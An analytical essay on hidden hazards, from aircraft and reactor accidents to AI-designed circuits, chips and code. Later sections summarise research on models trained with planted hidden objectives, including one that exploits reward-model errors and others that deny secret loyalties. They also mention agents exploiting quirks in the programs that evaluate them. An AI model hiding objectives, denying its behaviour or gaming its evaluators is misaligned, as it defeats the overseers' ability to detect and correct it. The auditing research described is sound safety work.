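On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed, but the decompression had swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the case to define the *epistemic accident*, one caused by a mistaken belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. Such accidents are likely to recur, because every copy of the design rests on the same belief. Downer expects more of them in highly innovative systems and thinks engineers learn a great deal from each one.

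Boeing had fitted the fuselage with straps meant to stop a tear and let one small panel flap open, releasing the pressure safely. Engineers thought that any crack would be detectable at an inspection before it grew past 40 inches, the longest the design could tolerate. On the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets suddenly joined up and overwhelmed the straps. Boeing had pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the intended life, without major cracks. But that section was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, badly glued and flown in salt air.

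Downer concludes that the accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable, and that its warning signals were "only visible in retrospect". The service history in FAA's *Boeing 737-200* makes this hard to accept:

- In 1970 airlines first reported corrosion in the glued joints between fuselage panels, and Boeing issued instructions for sealing them.
- In 1972 Boeing stopped using the glued design on new aircraft and told airlines to inspect older ones for corrosion.
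- From 1974 airlines reported that the straps were coming unglued, and Boeing added inspections for fatigue cracks.
- In 1987, after cracks had appeared in service, Boeing upgraded its instructions to an alert that covered the joint that later failed. The FAA made inspections compulsory only at another pair of joints, which statistics showed were more likely to crack.

Boeing had also evaluated Aloha's maintenance and noted the "deteriorated condition" of its heavily used 737s. The airline's FAA inspector could not get access to that evaluation. After the accident, a passenger reported having seen a crack in the fuselage while boarding.

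Downer is right about the straps. The FAA agrees that tests and fleet experience had seemed to confirm that they worked, and that people knew the joint's history without fully understanding its implications. But people could have found and repaired cracks in a joint already known to be bad without the correct theory of how cracks join up. On the evidence, the people responsible knew that cracking at the joint was a hazard but underrated it, and the sudden tearing of the roof was a surprise. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the airline's maintenance programme as the probable cause and lists failures by the FAA and Boeing as contributing factors.

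Downer replies in a footnote that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that close study always shows maintenance to be messier than it looks on paper. The FAA's account partly supports him, because airlines reported cracks throughout the 737 fleet after the accident. Aloha was therefore not unusually careless, but there were also more warning signs to find.

### Were there warnings to read?

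In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable, even without mistaken theories, because small failures sometimes combine in ways that nobody can foresee. The danger is greatest in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble spreads too quickly for people to step in. A university is complicated but loosely coupled, because the collapse of one department does not immediately bring down the others. A reactor is both complicated and tightly coupled. Perrow counted Three Mile Island, but not Chernobyl, as a normal accident.

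Perrow (1981) argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the signals before such an accident can be recognised as warnings only in retrospect. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, more than it could analyse. A B&W manager who had delayed acting on the Davis-Besse question told the President's Commission that his office had put more pressing work first, and Perrow believed him. Perrow also doubted that connecting every plant, laboratory and regulator more closely would help, because the extra messages would overwhelm them all.

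The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed Perrow's main example in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001). He compared Perrow's technological explanation with one based on management failures, especially failures to pass on information, and concluded that the management failures account for the accident. He also objected that Perrow's theory covers few accidents and offers little help in preventing them. Downer answers that recognising some accidents as unpreventable is useful because it gives society a reason not to build certain systems.

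Hopkins has a better case than Perrow on Three Mile Island. The crucial warnings were specific analyses by engineers at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), not routine reports among 2,000 others. Two months before the accident, B&W told the TVA engineer that it had already considered the matters he raised. Perrow himself wrote that the accident seemed "almost a simulation of two previous accidents".

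Repeated accidents are hard for the theory to explain, because an accident that needs a rare coincidence should hardly ever happen twice. Downer suggests that the exact combination at Three Mile Island might not recur if the plant ran for 10,000 years. That may be true if the combination includes every blocked filter and misplaced tag, but the events that mattered had already occurred together at Davis-Besse. The valve light, which Downer describes as malfunctioning, worked as designed, and people could have examined that design at any time.

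Perrow's wider point about volume still holds. He later partly agreed with his critics, writing that the vast majority of disasters have organisational and cultural causes and that only a few are normal accidents.

### The warnings that nobody counts

The evidence in the table is biased towards finding somebody who knew, because inquiries start with the accident and search backwards for documents that mention its cause. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows it happened, then makes those documents look more striking than they did when they arrived. For this reason, Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly.

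Suppose that 1 of the NRC's 2,000 annual reports described a hazard that would cause an accident, and that a careful reviewer would pick out 90% of such reports but also 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would select about 100 harmless reports, so each selected report would have less than a 1% chance of being the important one. An inquiry would find the important report and probably never look at the other hundred. This partly supports Perrow, but a national regulator can manage to follow up 100 reports a year, or about two a week.

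Perrow also pointed out that investigations examine only the systems that failed, and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. One such case occurred at Delta Air Lines in December 1998. A technician working nearby happened to notice cracks in the skin of a Boeing 727, which turned out to be part of a 20-inch crack formed by small ones joining up, as on the Aloha aircraft. Boeing's inspection programme had included the area since 1993, but the FAA's order making the inspection compulsory had not yet taken effect for that aircraft. If the fuselage had torn open, investigators would probably have called the 1993 inspection document an ignored warning.

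Inquiries can also miss people who knew of the hazard. House investigators had a huge archive on the 737 MAX, whereas no official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole. Unsurprisingly, the 737 MAX investigation found many more people with relevant knowledge.

For a fair sample, researchers would take all the warning reports of one kind from a chosen period, have engineers grade them without knowing what happened next, and compare the grades with the outcomes. They would have to record which warnings led to repairs, because a warning that prevented an accident otherwise looks like a false alarm. If only 1 report in 2,000 precedes an accident, a random sample would need about 6,000 reports for a 95% chance of including at least one that did. It would take less work to collect every report that preceded an accident and mix these with a random selection from the same files.

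French investigators compared Air France 447 with similar flights that landed safely, which helps guard against judging the pilots by the outcome alone. But the comparison covers how crews reacted, not how many equally serious warnings manufacturers and regulators received about faults that never hurt anyone.

### Remedies for each kind of ignorance

When someone already knows of a hazard, telling operators about it is an easy remedy. A letter to every B&W plant about the Davis-Besse incident, or a page on MCAS in the 737 MAX manual, would have taken almost no effort.

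If the people in charge know about a hazard and have dismissed it, telling them again achieves little. They need to record the conditions on which the dismissal depends, and someone else needs to check whether it still holds when those conditions change. On Ariane 5, the dismissal depended on the trajectory of the older rocket, Ariane 4. The FAA had a reason for limiting its 1987 order on the 737, but by then cracks had appeared on other aircraft at the matching joint on the opposite side from the one that later failed, so it was a good time for a second opinion.

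Finding a hazard that nobody knows about requires testing equipment in the condition in which people use it. From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. After the Aloha accident, the NTSB recommended fatigue tests lasting at least two service lives. Boeing's original test had already run that long, so duration alone would not have exposed the problem. Testing an old, corroded fuselage with failed glue would have had a better chance of revealing it.

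Safety margins can protect people from hazards that exploration misses, but only if they cover the type of failure that occurs. De Havilland gave the Comet extra strength against bursting, but this did not protect it against fatigue. Keeping to familiar designs is a broader kind of margin. Downer notes that aircraft makers adopted composite materials slowly because they would lose the benefit of decades of experience with how aluminium fails.

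After an unexplained accident, the safest course is to stop using the equipment until somebody finds the cause. The Comets stopped flying after the Elba accident while de Havilland made changes to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Those possibilities did not include fatigue of the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and another Comet broke up near Naples 16 days later.

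## 1996–2026: designs made by automated search and by AI

The Comet's engineers misjudged how long its cabin would last, but they had drawn every window and could explain its purpose. Since the 1990s, researchers have also produced designs in which most details were not chosen by a person. In the early experiments, a program generated thousands of candidates, tested them and kept the best. More recently, AI agents have written whole designs from a page of instructions.

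An *AI-designed system* is hardware, software or a trained model whose design comes mainly from AI or automated search. An *opaque system* is one whose behaviour no person can explain, even with full access to its design. Many AI-designed systems are not opaque, because the AI writes in the same languages as human engineers, who can read the result.

### Thompson's tone detector

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer program design a circuit to hold its output at one voltage when it received a 1 kHz signal and at another when it received 10 kHz (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

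Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells engineers can reconnect by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had 4,096 cells, but he gave the program only a corner of 100. He allowed no clock or components outside the chip, which engineers would normally use to measure time. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 billionths of a second, while the slower tone repeats every thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

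The settings for the corner formed a string of 1,800 bits. The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with high scores. Computer scientists call this a *genetic algorithm*. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time.

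Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. On a diagram of the circuit, he removed every cell with no chain of connections to the output, which left about half. He then fixed cells on the chip itself at constant values to see whether the circuit still worked. It needed only 32 cells, including a few he had removed from the diagram. One had an output that led nowhere, yet fixing it badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson thought these cells probably affected their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

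Thompson's automatic test missed the effect of some cells. Holding a single cell in one corner at a constant value lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but holding all the cells there constant made the circuit noticeably worse. He had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the rare errors.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search, the chip had stayed between about 26 and 36 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson heated it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output sometimes jumped briefly to the wrong voltage. Loading the same settings into a different part of the chip lowered the score by about 7%.

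None of this harmed anyone, because the circuit was an experiment. In a product that controlled something important, the temperature limit could have been a hazard, since the device might misread its input on a hot day. Anyone with the chip could have found that limit by warming it with a light bulb. The effect of the disconnected cells was much harder to find. Thompson had the complete design, but those cells looked irrelevant in the diagram, and only experiments on the chip showed that they mattered.

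He explained that engineers rarely face this problem because they divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and combine them into larger parts. This prevents them from using some of the chip's natural behaviour, but it lets them predict what the whole will do. Thompson's program had no such restrictions, so it could use effects that a human designer would have avoided or never considered.

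He proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only those that tolerated the variation would score well. He acknowledged that no such test could cover every combination of conditions.

### The oscillator that picked up a radio signal

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Paul Layzell tried to use a genetic algorithm to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The program tested its candidates on a board of electronic switches that could connect the transistors in any combination.

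The score rewarded both a strong output at any frequency and a steady frequency near 25 kHz. Layzell included the first reward because random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so without it the search would have had nothing to build on. Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target.

Some other circuits also scored well, but when the researchers connected an oscilloscope they saw only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the same laboratory, with the copper tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The program measured each circuit for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to pass for an oscillator's output.

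The researchers had anticipated interference from British mains electricity, which hums at 50 Hz, but overlooked another outside signal. To avoid rewarding a circuit for picking up the hum, they made the program ignore the frequency of any signal below 60 Hz.

Their other circuits depended on the laboratory in further ways.

| What a circuit depended on | How the researchers could tell |
|---|---|
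| The oscilloscope, which gave current a path to ground | The circuit stopped when they unplugged it |
| A soldering iron on a nearby workbench | Oscillation stopped when they disconnected the iron from the mains |
| The order in which the program had set the switches | The circuit failed when they set the same switches in a different order |
| The particular transistors | The frequency changed by up to 30% when they fitted others of the same type |

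The first of these would be especially hard for a tester to notice, because the instrument used to check the circuit was also keeping it working.

The false oscillators were harmless but useless away from those computers. Layzell could find them with an ordinary oscilloscope, but their scores alone gave him no reason to look. The successful oscillators were harder to explain. When the researchers simulated one with all the stray electrical effects they expected in the real circuit, the simulated version did not oscillate.

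The search would not have produced a radio if it had run entirely in a simulator, because a simulated circuit cannot receive radio waves unless somebody has programmed them in. But a search can exploit mistakes in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use such methods, mentions searches that revealed hidden bugs in the code.

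### How common are such surprises?

A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), collects 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them not documented before. Some systems met their stated objective without doing what the researchers wanted. Others broke restrictions their developers had thought unbreakable. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, so the surprises generally came up while researchers were trying to do something else.

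Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI". The 26 accounts show that it occurs in many fields and with many methods, but they were selected, so they cannot show how often. Researchers tell one another about systems that cheat, but seldom about the many that work as intended. Accident inquiries are biased in a similar way.

These collections include only surprises that someone noticed, usually because a researcher thought a result looked too good or too odd. Any such list would miss a hidden feature that looked normal and did not affect the score.

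### Radio chips that their designers cannot explain

Engineers now use AI to design hardware for manufacture. In 2024 a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published designs for wireless chips whose layouts came from a deep-learning system. According to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, the chips combine ordinary circuits with antennas and other structures that guide electromagnetic waves, and the shapes look random. Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

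The team could still measure whether a chip worked at its intended frequency without understanding its shape. Behaviour that nobody thought to measure would be harder to find. An engineer can estimate from the length of a simple antenna which frequencies it will respond to. This is not possible with a random-looking shape, so finding an unwanted response would require measuring over a much wider range of frequencies.

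No report describes a harmful feature in these chips, and the work has moved towards practical use. In *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), Princeton University announced that Sengupta would direct a $10 million project with government and industry. Possible uses include self-driving cars and health care.

### Circuits that engineers can check against an older version

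AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system, also proposes changes to hardware, but its proposals are much easier to check. It uses language models to write and revise code and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 it rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), to remove some unnecessary bits. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the proposal had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. Google then included it in an upcoming chip.

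AlphaEvolve wrote its change in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, so Google's designers could read it and compare it with the old circuit. For a piece of arithmetic, software can often prove that two versions give the same answer for every possible input, which testing cannot do. Thompson's disconnected cells could not have appeared in this design in the same way, because Verilog describes logic and gives a program no way to specify the use of stray electromagnetic effects.

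The change was modest, and Google acknowledged that another tool, used later in the design process, had independently found the same saving. Google also used AlphaEvolve to achieve a 32% speedup in a piece of the low-level code that runs its AI models. Engineers compared each proposed version of this code with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

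By 2026 Google was using the system regularly to design TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, says that one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the next generation of chips. The company does not describe the circuit there or explain how it checked the design. A counterintuitive circuit could still be safe if somebody proved it equivalent to a conventional one, but testing alone would be less reassuring.

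### A processor from 219 words

In March 2026 the start-up Verkor announced that its AI agent, Design Conductor, had designed a simple but complete processor in 12 hours. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reproduce the 219-word instructions they gave it in their paper, *Design Conductor*. They are describing their own product, and report a layout ready for manufacture, not a finished chip.

During the work, the agent found a serious bug in its processor design. A processor starts fetching the next instruction before it has finished the current one. If the current instruction turns out to be a jump to another part of the program, the processor has to discard what it fetched. The agent's processor failed to do this, so it carried out an instruction it should have skipped, and the third value it stored in the test was wrong.

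This bug would have made the chip unusable if it had remained, but it was easy to detect. The agent compared the design step by step with Spike, a program that imitates a correct processor of this type. Anyone with the design and Spike could have done the same.

Another problem would not have shown up in that comparison. If the instructions left out the limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a processor that gave correct answers and met every written requirement but was much slower at jumps and similar operations. Krishna and colleagues conclude that specifications for the agent have to be extremely precise and measurable, and that experienced human architects still need to guide it.

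*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an updated version of the agent, which designed four more complicated pieces of hardware. One was a language-model accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units, which took about 80 hours. The agent wrote the tests as well as the designs, usually using established software as a reference.

| Design | Reference | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
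| Encryption core | A standard cryptography library | Published test cases and about 100,000 random ones |
| Unit that adds and subtracts | A model based on a standard numerical library | 918,000 cases |
| Network switch that also does arithmetic | Tests written by the agent | About 23,000 packets |
| Language-model accelerator | A software version and data from a real model | A run through all 36 layers of the model, with a text length of 64 tokens |

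The adding unit takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, of which the agent tried roughly 1 in 20 trillion. But its tests included the cases that usually cause errors in such units, which is much better than choosing inputs at random.

The accelerator's full test used a text length of 64 tokens, the short pieces into which a language model divides text. Krishna and colleagues say they lacked the servers to run more, and that better equipment would allow a length such as 32,000 tokens, about 500 times as long. The full test could have missed a fault that appears only with long texts, although the agent also tested each part separately.

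One fault that the agent did find resembles the one on Ariane 5. The agent had built a unit for calculating exponentials and optimised it for the range of numbers that language models normally produce. In some situations the unit's approximation was too inaccurate, so the agent replaced it with a better one. The agent found the fault while tracing many small differences between the hardware and the software version. Most were acceptable losses of accuracy, so a less patient engineer might have dismissed this one too.

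The customer's instructions for the accelerator also included "we don't care about handling any error conditions", which is reasonable for a demonstration. But the engineers intend the design to be suitable for cars, drones and robots. A team that reuses it there would need to know that it has no error handling, and may never see the prompt that contains this instruction.

### A faster processor and the tests it passed

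In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, used AI agents to improve BOOM, a processor design that people had been improving for more than a decade. Working without human help, the agents took less than a month to produce a version that ran a standard set of benchmark programs 2.34 times as fast. It did so by completing 85% more work per clock cycle and running the clock 27% faster, but it took up 33% more area.

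Most of the human effort went into developing the setup around the agents, which took many months. Cui and colleagues warn that without the right setup, agents exploit quirks in the program that evaluates them, as Layzell's circuits exploited quirks in his scoring. The researchers therefore ran the tests in a separate environment that the agents could not see into or change.

*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) describes a way to guard against agents tuning their designs to the particular programs in a test. The agents develop their chips using a public test with a single set of inputs, and the researchers judge the chips on a hidden test with many more. But the hidden test takes its unusual cases from the specification, so neither test is likely to cover a behaviour that the specification omits.

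During the search, the Berkeley team checked each design on 128 samples of 30 million instructions, or 3.84 billion in all. They ran the final design on the complete benchmarks, more than 30 trillion instructions, and checked the results as well as the speed. This is a demanding test by the standards of university research, but a chip that executes a billion instructions a second would run 30 trillion in a little over eight hours, and 10,000 such chips would together run that many in about three seconds.

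Benchmarks also cannot detect every kind of hidden feature. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in human-designed processors used in millions of computers. To save time, a processor runs the instructions it predicts it will need next and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work leaves small traces in the processor's memory, from which an attacker can work out secret data. Programs still give the right answers, so they pass tests of correctness. Security researchers found the weaknesses by examining what else a processor reveals while it works.

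The Berkeley agents worked on this sort of machinery, including the part of the processor that does the guessing. Nobody has reported a security weakness introduced by the agents. They wrote their changes in a normal hardware language, so independent engineers could examine them once the researchers release the design. The system also records every version, which would help show when a feature first appeared.

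### Code that people can read, and whether they do

AI-written software has the same advantage as AI-written Verilog. One small example is a formula that AlphaEvolve wrote for Google's data centres, where software has to choose a machine for each incoming job. If a job would take up a fraction *c* of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

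−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would use half of each scores −3. One on which it would use 90% of the processing capacity and 10% of the memory scores about −10.1. The formula therefore prefers to use processing capacity and memory in balance, so that a machine does not run out of one while plenty of the other sits idle. By May 2025 Google had used it for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, according to Google DeepMind.

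Anyone who knows some algebra can check this formula for problems. If a job requested no memory, *m* would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Google's jobs presumably all need some memory, or other code handles the exception, but a reader can see within a minute that the case is worth checking. A mistake would also do limited damage, because the formula only ranks machines that other software has already found to have enough room. Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers could understand and correct it.

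Most software is far longer than one line, and someone who can read code may not have read all of it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what developers learn when an AI helps them. They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks using a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the time difference was too small to rule out chance.

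The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill developers would need to notice a hidden feature. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment was small and measured how well people learned a library, so it does not show how well an experienced team understands a large program written by AI. It does suggest that people can supervise the writing of working code and know less about it than if they had written it themselves.

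Unlike the Therac-25's software, AI-written code may have no human author to ask about it. A company can make up for this by having people review the code properly, but the review takes up some of the time the AI saved.

### Searching a trained model for a planted objective

Trained models are the most opaque of these systems. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by a training process, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about how the model will behave by reading them. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic put a hidden feature in a model to test whether people could still discover it.

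In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about the reward model's supposed errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

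Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three could examine its internal numbers and search its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included studying the model's internal activity, provoking it with unusual requests and reading the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it did not find the objective.

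The planted objective did little damage beyond making answers worse. An ordinary customer would have had about the same access as the fourth team, so the people best able to find such a feature are the developer's staff and any outsiders given the same access as staff. The teams had also been asked to look for something wrong, an advantage that most investigators lack and that the Therac-25's owners and the 737 MAX's pilots did not have.

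Only one team in the experiment had limited access, so its failure might have been due to its skill or luck. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) later tested the question on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked directly. Instead of human teams, they used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it different sets of tools.

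The agent did best with tools that test a model from the outside, particularly ones that used other AI models to write varied test questions. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, but the later project measured how well an AI agent could use each tool, and some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent. A skilled human team might get more out of the same access.

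The way the researchers had planted a behaviour also made a large difference to how easily it could be exposed. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. Models trained more thoroughly to deny the behaviour were harder to expose. The 2025 model had learned about its objective partly from documents, so the three successful teams may have had one of the easier cases.

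## Whether AI-designed systems would contain more hidden hazards

Nobody has compared the number of hidden hazards in AI-designed products with the number in products that people designed. Such a count would be hard to make, because a hazard that researchers can count is no longer hidden. Splitting the question into four factors makes it more manageable:

hidden hazards = number of features × share that are hazardous × share of those that nobody discloses × share of those that tests miss

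As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a product has 1,000 features and 1% of them are hazardous. The designers leave 20% of the hazardous ones undisclosed, and tests miss 10% of those, so the product has 0.2 hidden hazards on average. If AI made design so cheap that the product grew to 5,000 features, and the percentages stayed the same, the average would be 1.0.

| | 1,000 features | 5,000 features | 5,000 features, better disclosure and testing |
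|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (1%) | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Hazardous and undisclosed | 2 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| Hazardous, undisclosed and missed by tests | 0.2 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) | 0.2 (4%) |
| Chance of at least one hidden hazard | 18% | 63% | 18% |

For the figure to return to 0.2, the product of the last two shares has to fall fivefold. In the right-hand column, the designers halve the share they leave undisclosed, and the testers cut the share they miss from 10% to 4%.

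The shares are unlikely to stay fixed as a design grows. A thousand features form about 500,000 pairs, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million, so if hazards come from combinations, the hazardous share will rise with size. MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its ability to act repeatedly were far more dangerous together than separately. Disclosure also affects testing, because testers choose many tests from the designers' descriptions. If testers missed half of the undisclosed hazards instead of 10%, even the smaller product would have 1.0 hidden hazards.

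Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give a strong reason to expect more hidden hazards. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to understand, and they call "approval of AI-written output without comprehension" meaningless. They are writing about companies that use AI to build AI, but the argument applies to other design work. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is more hopeful about software. He expects AI to write mathematical proofs that its programs are correct, and he would trust these proofs even if the AI were unreliable, because "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof".

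### More features

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each of the company's engineers contributed per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Lines of code are also a poor guide to the number of features.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can check before accepting. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

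He and colleagues estimated that the number of changes adding features had grown 2.1-fold per developer, judging mainly by the changes' titles. If the number of features in the invented product grew by that much, the product would have 0.42 hidden hazards, and the last two shares together would have to fall by a little over half to offset the increase. A company could also use cheaper design to simplify a product, reducing its number of features.

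### Defects in AI-written and human-written code

Most of the evidence on whether AI designs are more faulty concerns software, and researchers have counted warnings and repairs rather than hazards.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects with versions that AI models wrote from the description attached to each one. Both were checked with *static analysis*, software that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The AI functions had about half as many lines and branches. The security results depended on the language. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security warnings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human code had more high-severity warnings. An earlier version, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated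 Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), covered only Python and Java and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI code.

Static analysis can flag code that never fails and miss code that is dangerous. It might have found nothing wrong with the MCAS software, which did what Boeing had specified. The AI models also worked from a short description, while the human authors knew the project around their code. Two of the three model families were open models that newer systems have overtaken. When Improta and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, about two-thirds of its answers drew defect warnings and about a third drew security warnings. But they had chosen the tasks from those most likely to cause trouble, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary work.

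In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined code that projects had already accepted, running similar tools before and after 302,600 AI-authored commits (recorded changes) in 6,299 projects. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still there in the latest version. Most of the problems, 89.3%, were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. Some were real errors, such as one in an Intel software library, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant it never defined. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later. These figures don't show whether people do better, because they don't include the same measurements for human commits.

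Khosravani and Mockus (2026) compared AI and human commits within the same projects in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They counted *reverts*, in which developers undo an earlier change. They also checked whether AI or a person had made the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. If AI commits were more likely to introduce bugs than human ones, AI should have made a larger share of those last changes than of all commits.

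| AI agent | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted | AI changes just before a human bug fix, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

On most of these measures the AI agents did better than people. Khosravani and Mockus consider the last column their weakest evidence, because their archive lacked many of the later commits, and the change that appeared to come just before a fix was often not the one that did. The comparison also depends on which tasks people give to AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured jobs such as documentation, testing and updating outside components. An agent's low failure rate on documentation is a poor guide to how it would perform on flight controls.

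He and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the same developers before and after they started using AI. Output doubled, but the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. The number of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-authored changes was also not unusual.

A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, so reverts do not capture hazards that nobody has noticed. The Therac-25 at Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its editing fault hurt anyone, so a two-week check would have found nothing. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts do not capture defects, incidents and difficulties with maintenance. The company also accepted about three times as many changes as before, so a flat revert rate would mean about three times as many faulty changes.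 If reviewers look less carefully, they may notice fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate down.

These studies do not suggest that AI introduces many more or many fewer defects per change than people do, at least on the tasks people now give to AI. If hidden hazards follow the same pattern, their number will depend mainly on how much more design work AI does and on how well people disclose and test its designs.

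### Reviewing and remembering a design

At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover about 84% of pull requests. The software engineer Osmani described the general problem in *Agentic Code Review*: "We poured machine-speed output into a system built for human-speed work."

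AI companies are having the same difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that people working on leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output rose.

A reviewer who reads every line of a program may still not learn why the designer wrote it that way. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that programmers should mainly be building theories of how their program solves a problem, with the program itself secondary. By a theory he meant roughly what an engineer understands about a design but cannot fully write down. One of his examples, according to the programming blog *Dave's Paper Notes*, was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group took it over but could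 not extend it effectively because they had not grasped the first group's theory. In a passage reproduced in ratfactor's *naur vs llms*, Naur blames the decay of programs on changes by people "without a proper grasp of the underlying theory".

If AI writes a design and nobody studies it, there may never have been a person who understood how it works or why it was designed that way. According to daily.dev's *Programming with AI agents as theory building*, which summarises one developer's view, AI agents seem to form this kind of understanding of parts of a program but cannot keep it from one session to the next.

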